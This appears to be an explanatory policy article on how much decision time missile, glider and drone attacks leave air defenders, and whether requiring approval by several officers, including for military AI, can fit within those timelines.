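# Decision time in missile and drone defence, and the limits of approval by several people

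## How an air-defence engagement works and who has to approve it

Air and missile defence means finding aircraft, drones and missiles in flight and stopping them before they reach their targets. Radars and satellites find the object, crews and computers identify it, and fighters, guns or interceptors (missiles built to hit things in the air) bring it down. An engagement is the sequence from detection to the check on whether the shot worked. Armed forces usually want a person, and sometimes several people, to approve the use of force somewhere in that sequence. Approval takes time, and an incoming missile may leave only minutes or seconds.

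### One object, from detection to result

Suppose a radar detects an object heading toward a defended airfield. It could be a ballistic missile, a cruise missile, a drone, or a friendly aircraft returning by the wrong route.

Detection needs a sensor in the right place. Satellites usually detect the launch of a ballistic missile, and the warning network predicts the point of impact and cues the ground radars, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), the US manual for joint air defence. (A new edition appeared in April 2023; the U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations* mentions small changes of wording.) Traditional early-warning systems often fail to detect small, slow, low-flying drones.

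Software or an operator evaluates radar returns and opens a track, which is a record of one object with its position, speed and presumed type. Units then share the track over data links. The Joint Chiefs of Staff caution that participants may have different identification data on their displays, depending on their equipment. Officers in two command posts can therefore be judging the same object on different evidence.

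Classification determines the type of object. On Patriot, the US Army's long-serving ground-based interceptor system, the radar classifies the object and the crew adds outside information and context (Hawley, 2017, *Patriot Wars*). John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, has worked on and off with Patriot since the late 1970s.

Identification determines who a detected object belongs to. A mistake can lead to fratricide, which means firing on one's own or allied forces. The best-known tool is identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a radio set sends a coded query and a friendly aircraft's transponder answers with the right code. A correct answer is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, since a transponder can fail or carry the wrong codes. Many small friendly drones also have no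 IFF equipment and look much like hostile ones. Crews can also identify an aircraft by sight, by its point of origin, or by matching the radar contact to an authenticated voice report. If they can do none of these, they rely on procedural rules. An aircraft that keeps to its assigned route, height and time counts as friendly, and one that doesn't may count as hostile.

Some systems can assign the identity automatically, including Patriot and Aegis, the US Navy's shipborne air-defence system. This saves time when the sky is crowded, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that it can also lead to attacks on friendly forces or civilians, or protect an enemy that the software has labelled friendly.

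The next step is the decision to fire, which depends on whether the object is a valid target under the orders in force and whether there is time to wait for better evidence. Under US doctrine, the commander decides how much certainty is required. In a raid by many aircraft and cruise missiles, some perhaps carrying weapons of mass destruction, a commander may accept weaker identification and a higher risk of fratricide so that nothing gets through.

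A launch requires a launcher in ready status and a firing command from a crew member or the software. Commanders have normally decided beforehand how many interceptors to fire at a target. No procedure can shorten the interceptor's flight time, so the last useful moment to launch comes well before the incoming weapon would hit. A Patriot operator can still abort the interceptor in flight, which leaves a short time to reverse the decision to fire.

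Finally, sensors and crew assess the result. If there is time, the defence can fire one interceptor, check the result, and fire again only if the first missed. The Joint Chiefs call this method shoot-look-shoot, and it saves interceptors. If a second shot would come too late, the defence has to fire more than one interceptor at the outset or accept the risk of a miss.

Every approval has to fit within the decision budget, which is the time left for human judgement after subtracting sensing, launch delay and interceptor flight from the warning time.

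### Who holds the right to order the shot

Engagement authority is the right to order a shot. American doctrine separates it from permission to label a track friendly or hostile, and from "commit authority", which lets a commander prepare by sending a fighter toward the object or directing a battery to track it. A unit that has committed to a target still needs engagement authority before it fires.

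The right to approve an engagement starts with the joint force commander, the officer in charge of all US forces in the operation, who normally delegates it to an area air defence commander. It can then pass to a regional or sector commander, a battalion's fire direction centre, or an individual firing unit. The level may differ by type of target. In an example from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, short-range units at the lowest level hold the authority for cruise missiles and drones, missile batteries hold it for ballistic missiles, and a sector commander or higher normally keeps it for enemy aircraft. The example comes without an explanation, but the reason is probably that a ballistic missile leaves little time and has nobody aboard, whereas an aircraft tends to leave more time and may turn out to have a friendly crew.

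The chain of approval is longer above the theatre level. Authority to fire the interceptors that guard the United States against long-range missiles originates with the President, and governments delegate some such powers before any attack.

How a unit uses its authority also depends on the mode of control. Under centralized control, the firing unit must ask the level above for permission to engage each track, and commanders normally choose this mode for aircraft. Under decentralized control, the higher level watches and steps in only when necessary, for instance to protect a friendly aircraft or to stop two batteries firing at the same target. In this vocabulary, "autonomous" describes a unit that has lost all contact with its headquarters, not a machine that chooses its own targets. The unit's commander then takes full responsibility under the orders already in force.

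Those standing orders do a good deal of the deciding. Rules of engagement state when, where and against what forces may use their weapons. They may, for example, forbid a shot across a border or at a target beyond visual range. Within them, the area air defence commander or a delegate declares a weapons control status for a given area and period. The status comes in three settings, and the same unidentified object fares differently under each:

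- **Weapons free:** crews may fire at anything they have not positively recognized as friendly. The unidentified object is a permissible target.
- **Weapons tight:** crews may fire only at objects they have identified as hostile. They have to hold fire until they learn more.
- **Weapons hold:** crews may fire only in self-defence or on a formal order, even at an object that everyone agrees is hostile.

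US unit commanders keep the right and the obligation to defend their own units whatever the weapons control status. A declaration of weapons free is a broad form of pre-authorization, which is permission to fire that a commander gives before the threat appears, subject to stated conditions. It uses none of the decision time available once the threat appears, because the commander has already given permission.

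### Approving a shot and stopping one

A system with a human in the loop fires only after a person approves, while one with a human on the loop fires unless a person stops it. If the person does nothing, whether from doubt, distraction or a dead telephone line, only the second system fires. Patriot offers both settings. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorize the engagement, and in automatic mode the system selects and fires at targets that meet set criteria unless the operator halts it.

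American policy uses similar categories under other names. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reports that the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons calls a weapon autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose targets and fire at them without further input from an operator, even if an operator supervises it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) matches human on the loop to these supervised weapons and human in the loop, roughly, to those the Pentagon calls semi-autonomous. The second match is only approximate because a semi-autonomous weapon may engage a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, such as one flight of enemy aircraft, so a single approval can cover several shots.

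The directive has long made an exception for urgent defence. In an earlier text, the Department of Defense allowed human-supervised weapons to select and engage targets, but not people, when defending crewed bases and vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks". A saturation attack involves more objects than the defence can process or shoot at in time. The 2023 version also exempted from senior review supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles, provided they fire at equipment and not at people, Breaking Defense reported. The wording may change again. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive so that AI respects the chain of command, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026).

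### Why anyone would want several approvals

A quorum, or m-of-n rule, requires at least m of n named people to approve before an action goes ahead. Under a two-of-three rule, the action can still go ahead if one person is absent or refuses, while under a two-of-two rule either person can block it. In this form, a quorum puts several humans in the loop, and the weapon is not fired if too few of them answer.

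In the chain of command described above, a battery may ask its battalion for approval, and the battalion may ask a sector commander. Several people may therefore handle the request, but one of them holds engagement authority and can approve it alone, so the chain does not require a quorum.

One reason to require a quorum is that a second person may catch a tired operator's mistake, such as misreading a display or taking a returning fighter for a missile. Hawley describes Patriot commanders in 2003 who apparently wanted a "second look" before the system could engage. But two officers who rely on the same false track will probably make the same mistake, and each added approver can wrongly refuse to engage a real threat, or answer too late.

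The other reason is to prevent misuse. Someone with sole control of a weapon could turn it on a political rival or an airliner, and requiring other people's consent makes that harder. For this purpose, whether the approvers answer to the same boss matters more than whether they have separate radar pictures. A second operator who must obey the first will catch slips but stop very little abuse.

Error is the main concern for individual shots, because a single interceptor fired at an incoming missile is of little use to a would-be dictator. Misuse matters more for orders that determine whom a whole force treats as hostile, or whether it may operate at home.

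Proposals to require several approvals for military AI mostly concern those wider orders. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, recommends that no single person control enough military AI systems to stage a coup. Orders should either pass through several officials in the normal hierarchy or need approval from several high-ranking ones, possibly with a judicial veto. For large groups of autonomous weapons that act together, the report suggests that bigger changes in strategic objectives could need more approvers. It describes these proposals as preliminary. A 2026 US Senate bill from Kirsten Gillibrand calls for designated human decision-makers with documented authority and the practical ability to override the system, for uses that include autonomous weapons, according to Small Wars Journal's *Gillibrand Bill Puts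 a Human in the Loop* (2026). Designating decision-makers does not by itself require two of them to agree. The standard objection to requiring several approvals is that defence leaves too little time for them. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official in charge of research and engineering, gave a hypothetical example in early 2026, reported by SecurityWeek, in which the United States has 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. He said that a human operator might be unable to identify the target by eye, and that an autonomous response would carry little risk "because it's in space".

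Michael was arguing against human approval of each shot, and if one approval takes too long, two certainly do. Hawley, a well-known sceptic of automation, agrees with much of this for ballistic missiles, and considers these engagements too complex and too short for direct human participation. But the low risk in Michael's example depends on the location. Hawley makes the same point by comparing Patriot with Safeguard, an American anti-missile system of the 1970s that ran almost without human help. Safeguard was meant to fight at the edge of space in a nuclear war, while Patriot works in lower, cluttered air, where a crew or a computer is much more likely to mistake one thing for another. Speed is a reason to automate in both places, but a friendly aircraft is likely to be in the way only in the lower one.

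The objection also doesn't apply to Forethought's proposal, at least not directly. People can spend hours or days discussing a change to what a force may shoot at, or to who commands it, while no missile is in the air. The decision to fire often cannot wait for a second opinion. Some decisions fall between these extremes, such as raising the weapons control status, switching a battery to automatic, or firing at one unidentified aircraft that is still some minutes away. Which of these decisions leave enough time for a quorum, and what replaces the quorum when there isn't enough?

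## How much time one incoming missile leaves for a decision

A quorum can approve a shot only if its members answer before the last useful moment to fire. For a single missile, a short calculation gives that moment from the distance at which the defence detects the missile, the missile's speed, and the time the equipment takes before and after the decision.

### The decision budget as a formula

Call the detection range r_d, and call the range by which an interceptor must hit the missile r_k. A missile that flies straight at the defended point at speed v covers the distance between the two ranges in (r_d − r_k)/v seconds. Part of that time goes on classifying the object (t_c) and part on the delay between the firing command and the launch (t_l). The interceptor then has to fly out to r_k, which takes r_k/v_i seconds at an average speed of v_i. The remainder is the decision budget, B:

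**B = (r_d − r_k)/v − t_c − t_l − r_k/v_i**

If B is negative, the defence cannot hit the missile by r_k even when nobody has to approve the shot. The formula assumes constant speeds and a straight course, but interceptors start from rest and some missiles weave, so the result is only an estimate.

Commanders have some choice over the interception distance r_k. Hitting the missile farther out keeps debris away from the defended site and leaves time for another shot if the first misses, but each extra kilometre shortens the decision time by 1/v + 1/v_i seconds. For a missile flying at 300 metres per second and an interceptor averaging 900, that is about 4.4 seconds.

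For a low-flying missile, the curvature of the Earth usually limits r_d. Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so a ship's radar cannot detect an object that is still below its horizon. RF Cafe's *Radar Horizon / Line of Sight*, a page from an electronic warfare handbook, gives the usual rule of thumb, which treats the Earth's radius as 4/3 of its true value because the atmosphere affects how far the beam reaches. Converted from feet and nautical miles, the rule is:

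**horizon in km = 4.12 × (√antenna height + √target height)**, with both heights in metres.

In an example from RF Essentials, an antenna 30 metres up can detect a target flying at 100 metres from about 64 km away. For a target at 5 metres, the same formula gives about 32 km. These are upper limits, since a weak radar or a small target shortens the range. Moist air just above the sea bends radar beams, which can hide a missile where the crew expects to detect it or reveal one where they don't.

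### A sea-skimming missile

Suppose a ship's radar antenna is 20 metres above the water and an anti-ship missile approaches at a height of 5 metres. The radar horizon for that missile is 4.12 × (√20 + √5), or about 27.6 km. In this example, an interceptor averages 900 metres per second and must hit the missile at least 3 km from the ship. Classification takes 10 seconds, and the launch delay is 3 seconds. These values are illustrative and don't describe any particular system.

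At 300 metres per second, a little under the speed of sound, the missile takes about 82 seconds to fly from the horizon to the 3 km line. Classification, launch delay and interceptor flight take up about 16 of those seconds, which leaves a budget of about 66 seconds for the decision. At 800 metres per second the missile covers the same distance in about 31 seconds, and the same 16-second delay leaves about 14. The budget shrinks by a factor of more than four, although the missile flies less than three times as fast, because the fixed delays take up a much larger share of the shorter warning.

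The crew may also want time for shoot-look-shoot. Suppose checking whether the first interceptor hit takes 5 seconds. The backup must still reach the missile at 3 km, so the check, the backup's launch delay and its 3.3-second flight, about 11 seconds in total, must fit between the first attempt and that point. A slow missile covers 3.4 km in that time, so the first attempt must take place about 6.4 km from the ship, which leaves about 51 seconds for approval. A fast missile covers 9 km, so the first attempt must take place about 12 km out. The interceptor needs over 13 seconds to get there, which leaves about minus 7 seconds for approval. With these values, the ship gets only one attempt at the fast missile, even if nobody has to approve the shot.

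The formula also gives the detection range that an approval of a given length requires. If the approval takes 60 seconds, the ship must detect the slow missile at about 26 km, just inside its horizon, and the fast one at about 64 km. To detect the fast one at that range, the antenna would have to be about 177 metres above the water. No warship has a mast that tall, so the ship would need a radar on an aircraft or on another ship. From an aircraft at 3,000 metres, the horizon for the same missile is about 235 km, and even the fast missile would leave more than four minutes for a decision. According to RF Cafe, however, most aircraft radars lack the power to detect small objects at such distances.

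Low-flying land-attack cruise missiles pose the same problem, and hills can hide them for longer. A distant launch adds little decision time if no sensor covers the route. A subsonic cruise missile fired from 1,000 km away flies for almost an hour, yet a lone battery may detect it only in the last minute or two.

### Ballistic missiles, short range to intercontinental

A ballistic missile burns its engines for a few minutes at most and then coasts under gravity, so its flight time depends mostly on its range. On the most energy-efficient path, a short-range missile climbs to a height of about a quarter of its range, according to *Hypersonic Weapons* (Wright and Tracy, 2023). A missile with a range of 300 km therefore peaks at about 75 km. It takes about two minutes to climb that high and two more to fall, so the flight lasts about 4 minutes. The same calculation gives about 7.5 minutes for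 1,000 km. At 3,000 km the curvature of the Earth matters, and orbital equations give about 15 minutes. These figures leave out air resistance and the time the engines burn.

An intercontinental missile from North Korea would take about 40 minutes to fly the 11,000 km to Boston, according to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study of whether the United States could stop such missiles. The boost phase, while the engines burn, takes three to five of those minutes. The midcourse phase, when the warhead coasts through space, takes 20 to 30 minutes, and the terminal phase, after the warhead re-enters the atmosphere, takes less than one minute.

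A battery that relies on its own radar gains little from a missile's long flight. Take the 300 km missile again, which arrives at roughly 1.7 km per second. If the radar picks it up at 100 km and an interceptor averaging 1 km per second must hit it at 20 km, the warning lasts 47 seconds. The interceptor's flight takes 20 of those seconds. With the same 10 seconds for classification and 3 for launch delay, about 14 seconds remain for a decision, no more than for the fast sea-skimmer. These numbers are illustrative too, but they help explain why Hawley considers ballistic missile engagements too short for direct human participation.

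### What satellites and forward radars add

In the formula, a distant sensor increases r_d. Infrared satellites can detect the hot exhaust of large rockets and of fairly small missiles. American warning satellites routinely detected Iraq's Scud launches in the Gulf War of 1990–1991. Engineers who design defences assume a delay before detection, although a spokesperson for the US Space Force's operations command told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the satellites detect launches "the moment they begin". *Space-based Missile Defense* (Wright, 2026) allows about 30 seconds before a satellite can reliably detect a solid-fuel missile, which has by then climbed to about 7 km. Even with that delay, the battery facing the 300 km missile would have over three minutes of notice, compared with less than one minute from its own radar.

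Radars near the launch site then take over. In the North Korean launch described in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Bullet Vs. Bullet* (2009), an American radar on the coast of Japan would detect the missile first, and a second radar in the Aleutian Islands would detect it moments later. For the defence of the continental United States, the American Physical Society expects notice within a minute of launch.

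How much of this extra time a crew can spend on a decision depends on whether the distant sensor only warns them or also lets them fire. Wright and Tracy distinguish three cases:

- **Cued organic defence:** distant sensors tell the crew where to look, and the crew fires after its own radar has detected the target.
- **Launch on remote:** the crew fires on another sensor's track, before its own radar has the target in range.
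- **Engage on remote:** the crew relies on remote tracking for the engagement, and its own radar need not have the target in range.

A ship stationed 20 km ahead of the one in the worked example would add about 67 seconds to the budget against the slow missile and 25 seconds against the fast one, if its tracking data were good enough to fire on. The crew would then be approving a shot at something their own radar had not yet detected, and if the forward ship misidentified it, the error would mislead every approver.

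An intercontinental missile leaves the most time. Suppose the defence has a usable track six minutes after launch, and an interceptor must hit the warhead at least ten minutes before impact. If the interceptor flies for ten minutes, the officers must give the firing command by about minute 20, which leaves them about 14 minutes to decide. If the defence wants to see the result of one interceptor before firing another, and the check takes a minute, the first must launch by about minute 9, so the officers have about three minutes.

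Waiting longer does not always give the defence better evidence. In the vacuum of space, a light balloon follows the same path as a warhead, and the defence has to tell them apart. The American Physical Society reports that the infrared sensors on current American interceptors first detect the objects only about a minute before projected impact, and cannot make out their shapes until the last few seconds. Officers who wait ten minutes before firing may know little more than they did at the start. The defence would therefore fire four or five interceptors at each object that might be the warhead. The study describes a working shoot-look-shoot capability as an "untested aspiration".

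### Hypersonic gliders

A rocket launches a hypersonic glide vehicle, which then glides through the upper atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound (Mach 5). Ballistic missiles also reach such speeds, but the glider flies low for much of its route and can turn.

Flying low delays detection by ground radar. A warhead on an intercontinental ballistic path climbs above 1,000 km, where a radar more than 3,000 km away has a line of sight to it. Wright and Tracy calculate that a typical glider flies at an altitude of 28 km at Mach 5 and 38 km at Mach 10. By the horizon formula, a ground radar could see it at those altitudes from about 700 and 820 km away. In practice the distance may be shorter, and in an earlier article they put it at a few hundred kilometres.

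Suppose a radar detects a glider at 300 km, and an interceptor averaging 1.5 km per second must hit it at 30 km. With the delays from the earlier examples, a Mach 5 glider leaves about two and a half minutes for a decision, and a Mach 10 glider leaves a little under one minute.

In that earlier peer-reviewed article in *Science & Global Security*, Tracy and Wright tested the common belief that gliders cut warning time sharply. They used flight data from the HTV-2, an American test vehicle, to model a long-range glider, and compared it with ballistic missiles launched on the same type of booster. Over 6,000 to 8,500 km, the glider was modestly faster than a ballistic missile on the energy-efficient path. An ordinary ballistic missile on a depressed trajectory, which is flatter and shorter, was faster than the glider at every range.

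Friction with the air heats a glider's surface to well over 1,000 degrees, so it glows in the infrared and satellites can detect it. By one calculation, a glider that starts its glide at 6 km per second would stay above the detection threshold of the older American satellites for the first 19 minutes, or about three quarters of its maximum glide distance. Newer satellites should be able to follow it for nearly the whole glide. After it became too dim for the newer satellites, it could still fly another 400 km and turn aside by at most about 200 km, so it might land anywhere in an area about the size of Pennsylvania.

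Breaking Defense (2021) asked whether the HTV-2, which last flew in 2011, was a good model for newer weapons, and noted that, according to the study itself, much better designs would change its results. This is a fair criticism of the maximum range, but it matters less for flight time. Wright and Tracy (2023) varied the glider's lift-to-drag ratio, the main measure of how well it glides, and found that it had little effect on the time needed to reach a given distance. They also estimate that the glider the Pentagon was then developing for the Army and Navy glides slightly worse than the HTV-2.

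Satellites may give a commander ten minutes' notice of a glider, but for most of that time no interceptor can reach it. Wright and Tracy report that the long-range American interceptors designed to hit warheads in space cannot engage anything below about 100 km. THAAD, an Army system that works at the edge of the atmosphere, cannot engage below 40 km, so gliders slower than about Mach 10 pass beneath it. Shorter-range systems such as Patriot must then engage them, and these have to wait until the glider is close. The commander can use the wait to decide whether to shoot when the glider arrives, provided the track is reliable enough and the glider's likely target is clear.

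These timings help in judging Emil Michael's example of having 90 seconds to answer a Chinese hypersonic missile. Wright and Tracy list the Chinese DF-ZF glider with a range of 1,200 km and a speed of Mach 5 to 10, so it would need roughly 7 to 13 minutes to fly that far. Ninety seconds is about right if the defence has only a ground radar and faces the fastest gliders, or if it tries to hit the missile soon after launch. Michael's remark that the interception would happen "in space" suggests the second case.

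### Hitting the missile while its engines burn

Boost-phase defence aims to destroy a missile before its engines stop. At that stage the missile is bright and fragile and has not yet released any decoys, and one hit could protect a whole continent. The United States has tried to build several such systems, but none got past development, according to the Washington think tank CSIS (2022). Interest revived with North Korea's tests of intercontinental missiles from 2017 on and with Golden Dome, the planned US missile shield.

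The limit is time. For missiles of regional range, Wilkening (2004), in *Airborne Boost-Phase Ballistic Missile Defense*, put the whole intercept timeline at one to three minutes. Intercontinental missiles burn for longer, but the interceptors usually have farther to fly. For a solid-fuel missile whose engines burn for three minutes, Wright's timeline runs as follows:

- **About 30 seconds after launch:** satellites detect the missile.
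- **About 45 seconds:** computers have tracked it for long enough to estimate an intercept point. This is the earliest "firing solution".
- **About 175 seconds:** the last moment for a useful hit, because a missile that loses thrust within five seconds of burnout can still reach much of its range.
- **180 seconds:** the engines stop.

An interceptor fired at the earliest moment has 130 seconds to reach the missile. If the defence waits 30 seconds before firing, the interceptor has 100. Liquid-fuel missiles take longer to detect but burn for longer. For North Korea's Hwasong-15, the American Physical Society estimates that the defence would have a firing solution after about 65 seconds and that the missile would burn for 289 seconds.

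The study uses "decision time" for any time after the first firing solution. In that time the defence has to establish whether the object is an intercontinental missile, a smaller one or a deception, work out the missile's type and course, and resolve doubts about the performance of its own system. People who wanted to consult each other would have to do it in the same half-minute.

In principle, a government can gain decision time by deploying faster interceptors or more of them. For a defence against a single Hwasong-15, the American Physical Society calculates that allowing 30 seconds for a decision raises the number of interceptors needed in orbit from at least 400 to at least 500. For a single Hwasong-18, which burns solid fuel for about 170 seconds, the number rises from at least 1,600 to at least 3,600. The increase is so steep because the delay cuts the interceptor's flight time from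 120 seconds to 90, and the interceptor spends much of that time accelerating. Its reach shrinks, and the area it covers shrinks with the square of its reach.

Wright obtained a similar result from the weight of the satellites. He examined Brilliant Swarms, a proposal by the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton for up to 2,000 interceptors of 40 to 80 kg each. If the satellites were spread evenly along their orbits, each would have to weigh about 855 kg to provide full coverage in the boost phase with no decision time, and about 2,490 kg with 30 seconds. In the company's original arrangement, in groups of five, the satellites would have to weigh nearly 20 tonnes with no decision time. With 30 seconds, the interceptors could not reach the missile in time at the acceleration Wright assumed.

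Decision time also limits interceptors based on ships or drones off the Korean coast. According to the American Physical Society, thirty seconds of it would shorten the distance from which a fast interceptor could reach a Hwasong-18 by about 135 km, leaving no safe position to fire from. Even with no decision time, such an interceptor could not protect Boston from a Hwasong-18 fired from north-central North Korea.

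There are also technical reasons to wait, even though these numbers appear to favour automatic firing. Between 30 and 45 seconds after launch the missile moves less than 10 km, too little to show where it is going. By 75 seconds it has travelled about 70 km and dropped its first stage, which confirms what fuel it burns. An interceptor fired earlier needs more propellant to correct its course, and it may be wasted on a missile that threatens nobody. Booz Allen's presenters appeared to argue that AI-based tracking would allow very early shots. Wright doubts that firing so early would be an effective strategy, even if it is possible. The American Physical Society says that machine learning and better sensors might save some time, but that nobody has measured how much.

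A mistaken launch could also do serious harm. Many interceptions of North Korean missiles would have to take place over China, and parts of interceptors that missed would fall on China or Russia. A successful hit might stop the rocket but leave the warhead intact, and it would then fall short of its target, on China, Russia, Canada or the United States. The study concludes that such a defence would need very high confidence that a missile was a threat. Michael's argument that an automatic response in space carries little risk therefore does not hold for this kind of interception, although the risk to friendly aircraft is small.

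The attacker can also shorten the timeline. Wright cites Defense Department studies which found that designers could build long-range missiles that burn out in less than a minute. The defence would then get its first firing solution 15 seconds or less before the engines stopped, too late for any interceptor to reach the missile. Aiming to intercept just after burnout, before the missile releases its warhead and decoys, helps only a little, because a missile with a single warhead can release it within 10 to 20 seconds.

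### Comparing the budgets

The table uses the values from the worked examples. Warning time runs from detection to the latest moment when a hit is still useful. Time consumed covers classification or tracking, launch delay and interceptor flight. The rows for the three shorter-range ballistic missiles with satellite warning are based on detection 30 seconds after launch, a hit at least 15 seconds before impact, and one minute for everything except the decision. These rows are optimistic, because a battery that cannot fire on remote data must also wait for its own radar. Differences of one second are due to rounding.

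| Threat | Warning time | Time consumed | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea-skimming cruise missile, 300 m/s, ship's own radar | 82 s | 16 s | 66 s |
| Sea-skimming cruise missile, 800 m/s, ship's own radar | 31 s | 16 s | 14 s |
| Ballistic missile, 300 km range, battery's own radar | 47 s | 33 s | 14 s |
| Ballistic missile, 300 km range, satellite warning | 3 min 20 s | 1 min | 2 min 20 s |
| Ballistic missile, 1,000 km range, satellite warning | 6 min 45 s | 1 min | 5 min 45 s |
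| Ballistic missile, 3,000 km range, satellite warning | 14 min | 1 min | 13 min |
| Glider at Mach 5, ground radar only | 3 min | 33 s | 2 min 27 s |
| Glider at Mach 10, ground radar only | 90 s | 33 s | 57 s |
| Intercontinental missile, hit in midcourse, one attempt | 29 min | 15 min | 14 min |
| Solid-fuel intercontinental missile, hit during boost | 2 min 25 s | 1 min 55 s to 2 min 25 s | 0 to 30 s, depending on the interceptors |

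## What changes when many drones and missiles arrive together

A slow drone leaves far more time for a decision than a missile does. The ship in the earlier examples detects a low-flying object by radar at 27.6 km, and its interceptors must hit the object at least 3 km away. A drone flying at 50 metres per second, roughly the speed of a propeller-driven attack drone, takes 492 seconds to cover the distance between those points. Classification, launch delay and interceptor flight take about 16 seconds, which leaves a decision budget of about 476 seconds, or nearly eight minutes. Several officers could discuss one drone in that time, but if 40 drones arrive together, the officers have to divide it among all 40.

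### Dividing eight minutes among 40 drones

If the 40 drones cross the horizon side by side and one officer takes 15 seconds to check each track and approve a shot, the officer approves shots at 31 of them before time runs out. The other nine pass the 3 km line without a decision. Handling all 40 would require the officer to spend less than 12 seconds on each. Even this assumes that the computer classifies every track at once, that the launchers cause no delay, and that the officer works for eight minutes without a pause.

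The officer can handle more drones if they fly in a line, because each one reaches the 3 km mark a little later than the one ahead. With gaps of 3.2 seconds, or about 160 metres, the officer has just enough time to handle all 40, although the whole line passes in only two minutes. An attacker therefore does better by bunching drones together or adding faster weapons. A slow sea-skimming missile that appears during the raid leaves only 66 seconds, so the officer must deal with it at once and can approve one fewer drone engagement for each such missile.

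More officers help if they divide the targets between them. If n officers are on duty, each target needs m approvals, and one approval takes τ seconds, the number of targets they can clear within a budget B is at most:

**N = (n / m) × (B / τ)**

Three officers working separately can clear 93 drones. If all three must judge every drone, they can clear 31, the same as one officer alone. Under a two-of-three rule they can clear 47, but only if each drone goes to two officers while the third works on another, and if the two always agree. If all three look at every drone, as they well might when they sit at the same display, they can again clear only 31.

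### Approving a group, a sector or a class

A quorum can keep up with a raid if it approves drones in groups. Suppose software sorts the 40 tracks into five clusters, and three officers together spend a full minute on each cluster. They finish in 300 seconds, with almost three minutes to spare, and all three have approved every drone, though only as part of a cluster.

Officers can also approve fire across a sector, for instance at any unidentified object within a given arc and below a given height for the next 20 minutes. That decision takes as long for 400 drones as for 40, but it is safe only if someone has first moved friendly aircraft out of the sector.

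The officers might approve a class of targets by description, such as anything that flies below 500 metres and slower than 70 metres per second. The speed limit protects friendly fighters, which fly faster than that even when landing, but not helicopters, light aircraft or friendly drones. It also excludes an enemy's jet-powered drones, which would still need approval one by one.

In all these cases the officers no longer check individual objects. Software or a junior crew member decides whether each track belongs to the approved set, and if the boundary of that set is badly drawn, anything inside it may be fired on. The officers' time is therefore best spent checking which friendly aircraft might cross the boundary and deciding when the permission ends. American policy already permits this kind of approval for semi-autonomous weapons.

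### Bottlenecks other than approval

A defence can clear a raid only as fast as its slowest step, which is often not approval. Radar may detect small drones late, for example. In *Countering the Swarm* (2025), Pettyjohn and Campbell of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, explain that existing air-defence radars were optimized for fast, high-flying jets. The radars that guide weapons detect small drones only at short range, and clutter causes false alarms. If the ship's radar first detects the drones at 5 km, the time budget falls from 476 seconds to 24, enough for one approval. If the crew accepts hitting drones as close as 1 km, it has 66 seconds, enough for four approvals. Ukraine gains time with microphones on mobile-phone towers, which pick up the sound of Iranian-designed Shahed drones along their route. Each microphone has a short range, but the network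 can follow a drone across the country.

Targets must also wait for launchers and guidance radars. Many interceptors need a radar to guide them, and the radar can guide only a limited number at a time. If each engagement occupies one guidance channel for 25 seconds, a ship with two channels can engage about 38 drones in the time available, however quickly its officers approve the shots. The ship may also run out of interceptors, since firing two at each of 40 drones takes 80. Cost matters too in a long campaign. *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026) reports that American warships in the Red Sea used interceptors that cost a hundred times as much as their targets to destroy hundreds of drones launched by the Houthi movement in Yemen.

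Lasers don't use up interceptors, but Gopalaswamy and Dant point out that a laser engages one target at a time and has to hold its beam on it for seconds before switching to another. Suppose a laser reaches 3 km, needs 5 seconds to destroy each drone, and takes 2 seconds to swing to the next. Drones that fly at it side by side at 50 metres per second are within its reach for 60 seconds, so it destroys eight. Pettyjohn and Campbell consider high-power microwaves the most capable technology against swarms. One pulse can disable several drones, but it would also affect any friendly drone in the beam, so a decision to fire applies to every drone there, whether or not the officers treat it that way.

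Then somebody has to match weapons to targets. Operations researchers call this the weapon–target assignment problem. Let V_j be the damage that target j would do if it got through, and p_ij the chance that weapon i destroys it. The defence wants the assignment with the lowest expected damage:

**expected damage = Σ_j V_j × Π_i (1 − p_ij)**, where the product covers the weapons assigned to target j.

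Choosing the best weapon for each target as it appears can lead to much more damage than necessary. Suppose a defence has one interceptor and one gun, and faces a drone that would do 1 unit of damage and a cruise missile that would do 10. The interceptor has a 90% chance of stopping the drone and an 80% chance of stopping the missile. The gun's chances are 80% and 30%. If the drone appears first and the crew uses the interceptor on it, the gun has to take the missile, and the expected damage is 7.1 units. If the crew uses the gun on the drone and saves the interceptor for the missile, the expected damage is 2.2 units.

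With 40 drones and three types of weapon, there are more than 10 billion billion ways to assign a weapon to each drone, so software has to do the matching, usually by approximation. It also has to redo the matching constantly, because the best use of every other weapon may change if an officer refuses one target or answers so late that a gun can no longer reach it. An approval that names both the target and the weapon can therefore be out of date within seconds. Officers can avoid this by approving only the targets and leaving the choice of weapon to the software. Gopalaswamy and Dant, who support Golden Dome, expect its interceptors in orbit to face the same matching problem at a far larger scale, with hundreds of launches, several interceptors able to reach each one, and no time for a person to decide on each shot.

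### Raid sizes in Ukraine and the Gulf

Raids in Ukraine grew quickly. In June 2025, Russia fired a record 479 drones in one night, according to TRT World's *Russia launches record 479 drones in overnight assault on Ukraine*. On 7 September 2025 it sent 805 drones and decoys, according to Ukrainian air force figures reported by DT Next. An officer who can't tell a decoy from an armed drone takes the same 15 seconds over each. Meduza's *Ukraine sends 992 drones at Russia in a single day* (2026) gives 948 as the most drones Russia has launched in one day, on 24 March 2026. In June 2026, Russia's Defence Ministry reported shooting down 992 Ukrainian drones in a day. The ministry publishes only interceptions, so nobody can calculate a success rate from its figure.

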